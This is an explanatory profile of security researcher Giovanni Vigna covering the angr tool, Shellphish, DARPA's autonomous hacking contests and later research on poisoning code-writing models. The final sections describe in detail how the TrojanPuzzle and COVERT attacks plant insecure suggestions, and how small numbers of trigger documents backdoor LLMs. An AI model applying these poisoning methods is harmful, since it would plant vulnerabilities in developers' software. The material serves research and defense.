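# Giovanni Vigna on AI agents for cybersecurity, offense and defense

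## Giovanni Vigna's career, hacking contests and the angr analysis tool

Giovanni Vigna is a computer security researcher, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the founder of Shellphish, a hacking team that competes in public contests. Much of his work with colleagues aims to make software find, exploit and repair flaws in programs as skilled hackers do. Lately this work relies on AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps and can use tools. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text and code to predict and generate more of it. In his recent research and public statements, Vigna maintains that agents can find and repair software flaws without people, that attackers can mislead AI systems through the text those systems read, and that AI currently favors attackers but could later favor defenders.

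Vigna earned his doctorate at the Politecnico di Milano, according to his biography at UC Santa Barbara. He co-founded Lastline, an anti-malware company, and was its chief technology officer. VMware bought Lastline in June 2020, Broadcom bought VMware in November 2023, and Vigna now leads Broadcom's Advanced Threat Prevention group. He also directs ACTION, a US institute for AI in cybersecurity. He therefore discusses the prospects of automated defense both as a scholar and as a senior employee of a company that sells it.

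Fauxware, a small demonstration program on the website of angr, an analysis tool that came out of Vigna's lab, illustrates the field's basic terms. It checks a username and password against its records and, if they match, opens an administrator's console. But the code also compares the password with a hidden word, SOSNEAKY, which works with any username. That back door is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. Typing SOSNEAKY is an exploit, an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Deleting the comparison with SOSNEAKY, but keeping the ordinary password check, is a patch, a change that removes a vulnerability while preserving the program's normal functions. In a capture the flag (CTF) contest, teams break into, and sometimes defend, deliberately flawed software, and hand in secret strings called flags as proof that they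 got through. An organizer could turn fauxware into a CTF puzzle by hiding a flag behind the login.

### iCTF and Shellphish

Vigna ran security exercises for his own students in 2001 and 2002. In December 2003 he held the first multi-campus exercise, with fourteen teams from around the United States. Teams from Austria, Germany, Italy and Norway joined in 2004, and the event became the International Capture the Flag, or iCTF.

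In the traditional form of the iCTF, every team receives an identical copy of a machine running several flawed services. Each team looks for vulnerabilities in its own copy, then patches them and uses them to attack the other teams. Stolen flags earn attack points. Defense points go to teams whose services stay both uncompromised and working, so a team can't protect itself by switching everything off. In 2015 each team had to bring a vulnerable service it had made itself. In 2017 the organizers opened the contest to non-academic teams for the first time, which drew more than 280 entries. Since 2023 the iCTF has been a week of standalone challenges, with separate divisions for high schools and undergraduates.

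Accounts differ on whether Shellphish began in 2004 or 2005. Team Shellphish (2017) wrote in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that Vigna founded it in 2005 to play the CTF at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas, with his graduate students. An abstract for a 2015 talk by team members at the CCC, a German hacker association, dates the group to 2004, and HITCON's *A Dozen Years of Shellphish*, a slide deck by the team, also lists members for that year. The group existed by the summer of 2005, when a report on the Information Security News mailing list named Vigna as leader of the team that had just won the DEF CON contest. Some of the students were probably already playing together in 2004, and the 2005 date probably marks the first DEF CON campaign.

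Shellphish spread to other universities as graduate students took academic jobs there and kept playing. The slides show a branch at TU Vienna in 2005 and others at Northeastern and Boston University between 2006 and 2011. By June 2025, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round of the DARPA AI Cyber* (2025), the team had grown to hundreds of people at Santa Barbara, Arizona State, Purdue and other places. Vigna and his colleague Christopher Kruegel guide it.

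Vigna argued on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in spring 2026 that contests between people are a flawed way to learn how hacking works, because there is always a superstar hacker who makes the team win. He said that people have to be removed to see what algorithms and analysis techniques achieve by themselves. Team Shellphish wrote something similar in 2017, rating one great hacker above a hundred mediocre ones and describing vulnerability analysis as the science of capturing and reproducing what great hackers do. Before LLMs, much of that reproduction relied on two techniques.

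### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. Early fuzzers fed in malformed data and waited for a crash. Later ones, such as American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), also record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and alter them further. The method is fast, works on large programs, and provides the input that caused each crash. But while a fuzzer can detect that some code has not yet run, it can't determine what input would reach it.

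Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *(State of) The Art of War*, give a program of about thirty lines that shows where fuzzing fails. The program reads some text and a number, and copies 100 bytes of the text into a space that holds 32 only if the number is exactly 825,457,031. The extra bytes overwrite neighboring memory. This flaw, called a buffer overflow, can crash a program or give an attacker control of it. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a fuzzer guessing at random a thousand times a second would need some fifty days on average to find the right one. Recording which code each guess reaches helps little, because a guess that is off by one takes the same route through the program as one that is off by a billion.

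Symbolic execution analyzes a program with unknowns in place of concrete inputs, then solves for inputs that reach a chosen point. Suppose a program tests whether an input number, *x*, equals 825,457,031. At the test, the analysis splits in two and records a condition for each branch, *x* = 825,457,031 for one and *x* ≠ 825,457,031 for the other. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions, takes the first condition and returns the number at once.

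The same reasoning can show that suspicious-looking code is safe. Later, the example program copies *x* bytes into the same 32-byte space, but only if *x* is below 100 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15 and 6 when divided by 11. A crude analysis might report another overflow, but the solver can establish that only 17 meets all the conditions, and 17 bytes fit.

Splitting causes trouble in the last part of the program, which checks 100 characters of the text and counts how many are the letter Z. A count between 8 and 16 triggers a second overflow. Each character is a yes-or-no branch, so the number of paths doubles each time, from 2 after one character to 1,024 after ten and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, after all hundred. Only about one path in a trillion ends with a count in the dangerous range, so an analysis that explores the paths one by one will almost certainly run out of time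 before it finds one. Researchers call this problem path explosion, and it affects any program with many branches, including nearly every program of interest. A fuzzer avoids it by running one whole input at a time and keeping no list of the alternatives. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues expect random testing to find this second bug, so each technique catches a flaw that the other misses.

### What angr added

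The 2016 paper introduced angr, a tool that gave both kinds of analysis a common foundation. The paper has eleven authors. Yan Shoshitaishvili is listed first and Ruoyu "Fish" Wang second, while Kruegel and Vigna, who led the lab, are listed last. The others are Audrey Dutcher, Siji Feng, John Grosen, Christophe Hauser, Mario Polino, Christopher Salls and Nick Stephens.

angr works on binaries, the machine-code files that a computer actually runs. Often an analyst has nothing else, because the source code is not public. Even with the source in hand, the compiler that turns it into machine code may introduce problems of its own. The paper mentions XcodeGhost, a malicious version of Apple's developer software that slipped hostile code into more than 40 popular iOS apps while compiling them.

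Angr's developers argued that most techniques for analyzing binaries never got beyond research prototypes, so each new group had to rebuild earlier work, and nobody could tell whether one method beat another because it was better or because it was better programmed. They therefore built angr from separable parts. One part loads the file, another translates the instructions of different processors into a single intermediate language so that one analysis can work on many kinds of chip, and others hold the state of the program's memory and pass conditions to the solver. The team used these parts to re-create a series of published methods, one over a weekend and another in two days, and released the core as open source for use from Python.

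They could then compare the methods while keeping most of the code the same. The test set came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had commissioned deliberately flawed programs for a contest between autonomous hacking systems. Each method had 24 hours.

| Method | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic execution | 16 | 0 |
| Symbolic execution, with and without merging of similar paths | 23 | 0 |
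| Fuzzing (AFL) | 68 | 0 |
| Fuzzing assisted by symbolic execution | 77 | 0 |
| Static analysis (reasoning about the code without running it) | 27 | 130 |
| Symbolic execution of single functions out of context | 25 | 346 |

Fuzzing alone found almost three times as many flaws as the best version of symbolic execution, which surprised the authors. The crashes found by symbolic execution lay on short paths, close to the start of the program, because path explosion kept it from reaching the rest. Merging similar paths, the usual remedy, revealed some new flaws but missed others that had been found without merging, because the merged conditions became too complicated for the solver.

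Symbolic execution worked better as an aid to fuzzing. Driller, the combined method, relies mainly on the fuzzer and uses angr when the fuzzer stops reaching new code. angr then retraces inputs the fuzzer has already produced. Each input follows a single path, so the number of paths to analyze doesn't explode. At every branch, the solver looks for an input that would lead into unexplored code, and Driller returns any it finds to the fuzzer for further mutation. Nine of the 77 flaws needed this help. The gain was modest in number, but the fuzzer had failed to reach these flaws in a full day.

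The test conditions made the work easier for all of the methods. DARPA's programs ran on a toy operating system with seven system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. Linux has over three hundred, and an analysis has to model the effects of each. Crashing a program is also much easier than breaking into it. When the team tried to generate exploits automatically for 126 of the programs, they succeeded with four. Many of the flaws could not have been exploited at all, but the team still judged the state of the art in automatic exploitation to be "fairly basic".

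angr has lasted. Shellphish built its 2016 contest system, Mechanical Phish, on it, and the developers were still publishing new versions on PyPI (2026), the Python package index, in November 2026. On fauxware, half a dozen lines of Python that ask for any input leading to the welcome message return an empty username and the password SOSNEAKY. The current release also lets AI assistants operate angr directly, so an LLM can call on the solver as one of its tools.

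### iCTF 2026

The 2026 iCTF ran from March 9 to March 13. According to *The 2026 iCTF Competition*, a set of slides by the organizers, Shellphish, teams had to find a flag in a downloaded file in some challenges and steal one from a remote service in others. In a new type of challenge, they had to write and upload an AI agent, which then had to solve the challenge alone.

About a week after the contest closed, Vigna told the podcast's host, Gary McGraw, that an entry from Anthropic, the company that makes the LLM Claude, had won the undergraduate division. Because Anthropic was sponsoring the contest, the organizers had let it connect any agent it chose, and the agent played without a human operating it. Vigna also said that an AI, which he did not name, had solved one challenge in 58 seconds. He had spent a long time writing a challenge meant to be feasible for a person and very hard for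 a machine, and Claude solved it in two hours. His students preferred an easier defense, which was to put misleading comments in the code.

The official results, ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026), do not mention any of this. They list three top undergraduate teams, bi0s from India, the Weingarten Wiresharks from Germany and RedW1ngs from Mexico, and name Anthropic only as a funder of cash prizes. The two accounts need not conflict. Undergraduate teams had to pass a manual check and have an academic advisor, so a sponsor's program was unlikely to qualify for a place, whatever it scored. Still, the claim that it won depends on Vigna's word. He was in a good position to know, but neither he nor the institute reported the entry's score, which model it used or how many of the 25 undergraduate challenges it solved.

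Anthropic has described Claude's results in earlier contests, including one in June 2025 for about 180 teams from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of that contest's 30 challenges in the first hour and stood fourth, but it solved only two more in two days and finished 39th. A solve in under a minute fits a pattern already visible in 2025, when Claude was very quick on the problems it could do at all. Finishing first after five days is newer, but because the opponents were undergraduates, it is hard to say how much of the difference is progress.

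The agent was also "unmanned" only during the week of play. Somebody had to build and equip it beforehand, which Vigna thinks takes expertise. He told McGraw that an LLM becomes useless with 55 tools but can be extremely effective with three, if they are the right three. Choosing them takes a deep understanding of security. When McGraw asked whether the skill of a great hacker had moved from finding flaws to designing the machine that finds them, Vigna said that it largely had.

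## Programs that find and repair software flaws without human help

One of Vigna's reasons for full autonomy is that it shows how much a team's tools achieve by themselves, which a star hacker can hide. Team Shellphish added that a ban on human help forces researchers to turn what hackers do by intuition into algorithms. Defenders also face a problem of scale. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, Vigna compared a defender to a goalkeeper, who has to stop every shot while the attacker needs only one goal. *Mechanical Phish* (2018), an article about Shellphish's first autonomous system, argues that highly skilled analysts can't keep up with all the software in use. If so, a defense that depends on experts will leave most programs unexamined.

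DARPA has twice tested this idea with contests for cyber reasoning systems, which find and patch vulnerabilities, and in some contests exploit them, without human help. Shellphish reached the finals of both.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

Seven systems competed in the final in Las Vegas in August 2016, over 95 rounds of at least five minutes each. All received the same flawed programs. Each system could send the organizers patched versions of its own programs and exploits to run against opponents. An exploit counted if it crashed a program while setting two of the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots) to agreed values, or if it read four consecutive bytes of secret data.

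For each program in each round, a team earned

score = availability × security × attack.

Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if a patch broke or slowed the program. Security was 2 if no opponent had exploited the program that round and 1 otherwise. Attack rose from 1 to 2 with the share of opponents the team was exploiting. The three scores were multiplied, so a program that worked perfectly, resisted attack and attacked nobody earned 100 × 2 × 1 = 200 points, and an enemy exploit halved that. But installing a patch took the program offline for a round, and it scored nothing in that round. A patch could lose a team 200 points and save it 100 for each round of exploitation it prevented, so it had to prevent two such rounds to make up for the loss.

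The tools described in Team Shellphish's article show how Mechanical Phish would handle a typical flaw. Suppose a program asks for a password, then copies the user's next line into a space too small for it. Fuzzing alone gets stuck at the password, so Driller uses angr to solve for it, then resumes fuzzing until an overlong line crashes the program. The extra bytes have overwritten the return address, the stored location from which the program should continue.

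The system must still turn the crash into an exploit. A tool called PovFuzzer changes the input one byte at a time to find which bytes control the return address and a second register. This is quick but fails if the program does anything complicated to the input, such as multiplying it. A slower tool, Rex, then uses angr to derive formulas that relate the input to memory at the moment of the crash. The organizers set the required register values only when the exploit ran, so Rex included a constraint solver in the exploit to compute the right bytes.

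For defense, the patching tool Patcherex added code that scrambled each function's return address with a random number when the function began and unscrambled it before the function ended. An attacker who overwrote the address could no longer use it to control the program. Patcherex applied this and other general protections whether or not Mechanical Phish had found a flaw. The team had also planned repairs for specific flaws, but lacked the people to finish them. Mechanical Phish therefore hardened programs rather than patching them in the strict sense, so the overflow in the example would have been harder to exploit but would have stayed in the code.

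Mechanical Phish deployed its patches by a fixed rule. If it had an exploit ready in a program's second round, it waited one round before patching so that the exploit could run against unpatched opponents. Otherwise it installed the patch immediately, choosing the version likely to run fastest. If the organizers' feedback then showed that the patched program worked badly, it restored the original and never patched that program again.

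Mechanical Phish came third with 254,452 points, behind Mayhem with 270,042 and Xandra with 262,036, and won $750,000. It exploited the most programs (15) and lost secret data on the fewest (12). According to Team Shellphish, its patching rule was one of the worst it could have chosen. The team had assumed that opponents would exploit about 70 percent of the programs, but very few were exploited. Of the 78 programs the system patched, 10 broke and 7 became too slow. A timing bug also made it submit some patches repeatedly, and each resubmission took the program offline for a round. The team estimated the total loss from downtime at around 17,000 points.

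It then recalculated the result for other strategies:

| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch almost everything immediately (actual) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Connect and do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch only after attacking | 271,506 | 1st |

These figures rest on the generous assumption that the other systems would have behaved the same way, but the direction of the effect is clear. Mechanical Phish also had bugs. It found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15, partly because one stray line of code made PovFuzzer skip every challenge that consisted of several programs.

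Software carried out the whole cycle of attack and defense for about ten hours without human help, which supports Vigna's view that this is possible. The match gives weaker support to his argument about measurement, because decisions people had made beforehand still affected the result. Shellphish guessed wrong about how often programs would be exploited, and this lost it more points than separated it from first place. Mayhem won despite being offline for most of the second half. The ranking was therefore a poor guide to which team had the best analysis techniques. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) describes a later version of Mechanical Phish that used human assistance.

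### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

The second contest was closer to ordinary software maintenance. Systems received the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. They did not attack one another, and they could use commercial LLMs. The organizers planted most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones but writing new code so that an LLM could not have seen them in training. DARPA (2024) reported that nearly 40 systems in the 2024 semifinal together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. Seven teams went on to the final.

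*SoK*, a systematic study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), describes four tasks: searching a whole codebase for flaws within twelve hours, searching a recent change to one within six, judging whether warnings from other analysis tools were correct, and bundling findings by matching each patch to the flaw it fixed. A proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrates a flaw by triggering a detectable failure, earned up to 2 points. A patch earned up to 6, a judgment on a warning up to 1, and a bundle up to 7, though an incorrect bundle lost points. The value of every submission except a bundle fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a perfect patch submitted halfway through was worth 4.5 points.

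The organizers then multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. The fourth power keeps the penalty very small when few submissions are inaccurate. A system that was right 90 percent of the time lost 0.01 percent of its score, and one that was right half the time lost about 6 percent.

### How ARTIPHISHELL worked

Shellphish's entry, ARTIPHISHELL, had the widest range of techniques in the final, according to Zhang and colleagues. It ran fuzzers alongside LLM agents and passed results between them. One component, Grammar Guy, addressed an old weakness of fuzzing, which is that random changes to a PDF or a web address usually produce something the program rejects at once. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), Grammar Guy had an LLM write a grammar, a set of rules for producing valid inputs, and revise it based on which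 code the inputs had failed to reach. Trail of Bits pieced this account together from interviews and, though a rival finalist, singled out the tool for praise.

In a second line of work, LLMs and conventional code scanners each marked places that might be vulnerable, and a weighted vote combined their results into a ranking. Agents took the most likely candidates in order, looking first for an input that reached the suspect code and then for one that made it fail. They wrote short Python programs to generate these inputs. When an attempt came close but did not succeed, the fuzzers used its input as a starting point.

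Once ARTIPHISHELL had proof of a flaw, it looked for the underlying cause and tried two kinds of patcher. One was a set of LLM agents that could explore the code, propose a change and criticize it. The other explored the code with conventional program analysis and used a single LLM request to generate the patch. The patched program then had to compile, pass the project's tests and withstand up to 20 of the inputs that had triggered the flaw. An LLM critic checked for superficial fixes, and a fuzzer tested the patched program for five minutes. On the podcast, Vigna described the process as one agent writing a patch, another breaking it and the first trying again.

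This was much closer to real repair than the blanket hardening of 2016. ARTIPHISHELL never submitted a patch without a proof, and it held each patch for at least an hour in case it found a better one that fixed several flaws together.

### The final

The seven systems ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025 without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for LLMs. Zhang and colleagues report the scores below, with the penalty already deducted from the other columns.

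| Team | Proofs | Patches | Warnings judged | Bundles | Accuracy penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
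| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Shellphish came fifth. It had the smallest accuracy penalty, and all 11 of its scored patches were accurate. At the award ceremony, it received a prize for a passing-patch rate above 95 percent. It fell behind because it produced too few patches. By the study's counts, Shellphish and second-placed Trail of Bits each had about 28 accepted proofs, but Trail of Bits also had 19 good patches. Patches also counted toward bundles, so Shellphish fell behind there too.

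These rules gave cautious teams little advantage. Fewer than a third of Theori's patches were accurate, yet Theori lost only 16.3 points and still finished well ahead of Shellphish. Caution alone does not explain Shellphish's result, however. Zhang and colleagues also list a configuration fault in its system among the critical bugs of the final, and they warn that the contest's logs are too incomplete to explain most individual misses. Shellphish spent $54,900 on computing but only $2,900 on LLMs, a tenth of what the winner spent on them, which may mean that many of its agents had less work than the team intended.

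The study concludes that reliability and accuracy decided the ranking. The evidence for reliability is strong. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped working partway through, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring to the end. Team Atlanta wrote that it ran several independent systems in parallel because a single bug can disable such a system. Accuracy mattered mainly between second and third place, where a penalty erased Theori's narrow lead.

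Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the planted flaws were by running an ordinary fuzzer for up to six hours, pointed at the right part of each project. It found 34 of the 63 flaws. These included 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs must often follow strict formats. The finalists together solved 22 flaws that the fuzzer could not, and the researchers credit LLMs for most of that gain. But they concluded that a system that reliably applied just the basic techniques would have placed in the top three. They judged that Shellphish had over-engineered its system and made it less reliable.

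That verdict comes partly from competitors. The study's senior author, Taesoo Kim, led Team Atlanta, and other authors come from Texas A&M, the home of the fourth-placed team. The finding that sound engineering beats technical variety reflects well on Team Atlanta, which won. But the study also lists Team Atlanta's failures, and its scores match those DARPA announced. In 2017, Team Shellphish also described much the same weakness in its own work, admitting that it had joined Mechanical Phish's components together at the last minute.

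### Checking the claims of success

Vigna's ACTION AI Institute gave a more favorable account, calling ARTIPHISHELL's debut a success without mentioning that it finished fifth. It reported that the finalists had found 77 percent of the planted flaws, patched them in 45 minutes on average, and spent about $152 to identify and patch each one. These figures come from DARPA and describe the seven teams together.

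The seven systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). The earlier figure of 77 percent is out of date. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the award presentation by Carney, the contest's program manager, gave the number of planted flaws as 70. The organizers later determined that there had been only 63, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) includes the correction. ARTIPHISHELL's accepted proofs cover at most 44 percent of the planted flaws.

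DARPA reported an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. ARTIPHISHELL deliberately waited an hour or more, so its own average was almost certainly longer.

The institute misuses the $152 figure. Carney's slides define it as the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a judged warning or a bundle, and finding and patching a single flaw would normally involve several of these. Even with that definition, the figure is hard to reproduce. The teams spent $359,000 in all, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes, but the study counts only about 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and some of those were incorrect. DARPA may have counted duplicates, or only the $82,000 spent on LLMs. A cruder measure, dividing a team's total spending by its number of accurate patches, gives roughly $5,300 per patch for Shellphish and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. Both are in the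 "thousands of dollars" range that the institute attributes to manual work.

The institute also described ARTIPHISHELL's patches as mathematically sound. The checks listed in the study are tests, fuzzing and review by an LLM, and none of them proves a patch correct.

Other discrepancies are less serious. DARPA announced 18 previously unknown real flaws and the study lists 25, probably because the researchers worked later from the full records and separated similar crashes more finely. UC Santa Barbara and the institute say ARTIPHISHELL has more than 60 agents, while Zhang and colleagues count 53 components. These numbers measure different things, since a component can contain several agents, as the patcher does, and some components are fuzzers or scanners with no agents.

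All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source. ARTIPHISHELL also became a company of the same name. Its chief executive comes from the Arizona State part of the team and has $1.5 million to turn the system into something businesses will use, according to Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder*. The institute's account also mentions the startup, which is another reason to read that account as promotion.

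### Logic flaws and the question of intent

Vigna expects people to keep two jobs. The first is equipping agents with the few tools that will help them. The second is finding logic flaws, where code works as written but the design is wrong. He said on the podcast that LLMs will probably handle routine matters such as database queries more safely than most programmers. But they will also build a terrible idea on request. His example was a social network where people share the secret words to their cryptocurrency wallets, which could be correct in every line of code. He thinks future hackers will look for flaws such as a broken procedure for renewing a contract, while LLMs compete with each other over memory errors.

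As a remedy, Vigna proposes having the model question the developer. Few programmers write down what a program is supposed to do, so the model would ask while they write the code. It might point out that calling two functions in a different order gives a different result, and ask whether the developer meant that. The answers would provide a statement of intent to compare with the code. Vigna presented this as an idea he wants to explore and said the field has not achieved it yet.

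The AI Cyber Challenge barely tested any of this, because a proof had to trigger a failure that the contest's software could detect. The wallet-sharing network would have scored nothing, and no general detector can check who is entitled to renew a contract. Some of the Java flaws were closer to this kind of problem. In a path traversal, for example, a crafted file name lets an attacker reach files outside the folder that a program is meant to use. The program doesn't have to crash for a detector to catch this, because escaping the folder is wrong in almost any program. The finalists found several such flaws that fuzzing had missed.

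Faulty patches in the 2026 study provide some indirect evidence about intent. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the inputs that triggered each flaw and asked for repairs. Of 53 patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 20. One had stopped an attack on a file-compression library by rewriting links inside archives, when it should only have refused the dangerous ones. The program no longer failed, but it also no longer did what its developers intended. The test used a model from February 2025, so the error rate is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The finalists' systems also repaired 16 flaws that neither Claude Code nor a second simple agent repaired.

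A more recent paper, *Code-Augur* (2026), addresses this problem by having agents infer a specification, a statement of how a program should behave, and use it to detect vulnerabilities. This is close to Vigna's proposal, except that the agents work out the intent themselves. That should help where code breaks a rule the rest of the program follows. It is less likely to help with the wallet-sharing network, where the developer's intent is itself the flaw. Asking the developer to confirm that intent might not help either, unless the model also flagged the intent as a flaw.

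## How text can mislead AI systems that write or inspect code

An AI system that writes or inspects code relies on text from strangers, both in the public code it is trained on and in the files, comments and documentation it reads during a task. Vigna and his colleagues have studied how an attacker could use the training data to change what such a system writes. More recently, he has warned that people underestimate how much the ordinary English an agent reads can determine its actions.

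### Planting insecure suggestions

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applied it to coding assistants, which suggest how to continue a programmer's file. Hojjat Aghakhani of UC Santa Barbara led the work and did part of it as an intern at Microsoft. Vigna and Kruegel are among the ten authors, and most of the others worked at Microsoft.

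The main example is a website made with Flask, a Python toolkit, where a profile page inserts the user's name into a template. Flask's function `render_template` does this safely because it neutralizes any web code in the name by default. The call `jinja2.Template().render()` fills in the template without that protection. Someone could then enter a small program as a name, and it could run in the browser of anyone who viewed the page, a flaw called cross-site scripting. A clean model typically suggests the safe function, but the attacker wants the model to suggest the insecure call.

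In the simplest attack, which other researchers had devised, the attacker takes real files that use the safe function, swaps in the insecure call and publishes the results where model developers are likely to collect them. This is easy to catch because the code scanner Semgrep has a rule for the insecure call, and that rule flagged every poisoned file.

COVERT, one of the team's two new attacks, hides the same code in a docstring, which is text that documents a Python program and doesn't affect how it runs. Scanners usually skip docstrings for that reason, but a language model trains on the whole file. A defender could still detect COVERT by searching all the text for the insecure call.

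TrojanPuzzle, the other new attack, defeats that search by leaving out part of the call. It works because 98 percent of files that use `render_template` have a line importing it from Flask, so the word "render" is already in the file. In each poisoned copy, the attacker replaces "render" with a random word in both the import line and the insecure call. One copy has "Home" in both places, another has "All" and another "family". None contains the complete insecure call, but together they train the model to copy the word from the import line into the call. When a developer's file has the real import line, the model copies "render" and produces the complete insecure call.

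The team tested the attacks on two versions of CodeGen, Salesforce's family of public code-writing models, with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They fine-tuned, or further trained, each model on 80,000 Python files, including 160 poisoned files that consisted of 16 copies of each of ten originals. They repeated this for four kinds of flaw: cross-site scripting, path traversal, database queries that an attacker can alter, and a way of loading data files that can run code hidden in them. For each flaw, they took 40 files the model had not seen, cut them off just before the safe code and asked the model to complete them. An attack succeeded on a file if at least one of ten completions contained the insecure code the attacker had chosen.

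| Test | Openly planted code | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, 160 poisoned files in 80,000 | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| Smaller model, 160 poisoned files in 160,000 | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.00% |
| Larger model, 160 poisoned files in 80,000 | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |

These rates are averages over the four flaws and three passes through the training data. Before poisoning, the smaller model produced the insecure code for an average of 3.75 percent of the files, so even TrojanPuzzle raised the rate about fivefold. Hiding the code in documentation barely reduced the attack's success rate, so a filter that checks only executable code gives little protection. Halving the poisoned share made no real difference to TrojanPuzzle's rate and lowered the rates of the other two attacks by about six percentage points.

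The web-template example was the hardest of the four. The insecure call appeared only seven times in the 18,310 public projects the team had collected, and they suspect the models had rarely seen it. The attacks worked best on flaws whose insecure code was already common.

### How far the result reaches

The models were small and are now old. The success rates also favor the attacker, because the team tried three settings for how varied the suggestions should be and reported the highest rate. A developer who gets one suggestion instead of ten would see the insecure code less often.

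TrojanPuzzle also needs the developer's file to contain the missing word. Web templates nearly always do, but only 37 percent of the relevant database files contained the characters that the attack had to copy. The attack also became less effective with more training. For path traversal, it succeeded on 52.5 percent of files after two passes through the data and on 17.5 percent after ten, although the data still contained the poison.

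Finally, the attack depends on developers accepting suggestions with little checking. A scanner that catches the template call in training data would also catch it in a finished program. Aghakhani and colleagues left such checks out of their evaluation because the planted code doesn't have to be a security flaw. A cloud company, for instance, could poison a model to recommend its own libraries over a rival's, and security scanners wouldn't flag it. This is a fair reason to study defenses against poisoning itself, but it doesn't make the insecure suggestions in the experiment harder to catch.

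Filtering the training data has obvious weaknesses. A defender could look for near-duplicates, since the attack makes many similar copies, but an attacker could evade this by adding random comments to each copy. Methods that look for unusual activity inside the model produced many false alarms in earlier work.

The team tested fine-pruning, a way to repair a poisoned model. It removes the neurons (a model's small computing units) that are least active on clean data, then trains the remaining ones on clean data. For path traversal, removing 4 percent of the neurons and making ten training passes over 10,000 clean files cut TrojanPuzzle's success rate from 55 to 25 percent. The other two attacks' success rates fell from around 80 percent to just over 50, and the models became slightly worse at programming. Much of this gain may have come from the extra training, since continued training on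 the poisoned mixture also weakened the attacks, though with far more data. Fine-pruning also requires a clean set free of poisoned files. When the team added ten poisoned files to it, three passes gave no protection, though ten passes still helped.

### Counting the poison

The halved-share test suggested that the number of poisoned files might matter more than their percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, later tested this on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the training data, they planted documents where gibberish followed a trigger phrase, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

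A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough for every size of model. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training data. If success depended on that percentage, the largest model would have required more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the team taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

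This weakens the hope that modern training sets are large enough to drown out an attacker. But gibberish is simpler for a model to learn than a particular insecure function call in a particular context. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened another planted behavior, a switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviors survive the safety training that companies give models before release.

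The rule also does not hold for every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a LessWrong post, describes one that depended on the share of poisoned data. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on twice as many of each. Two-fifths is far more than an outsider could hope to control in a web-sized training set, so this attack mainly threatens small fine-tuning sets.

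Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can even make poisoned training data more effective. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from the output of a copy of itself even when that output seems unrelated. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists made for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

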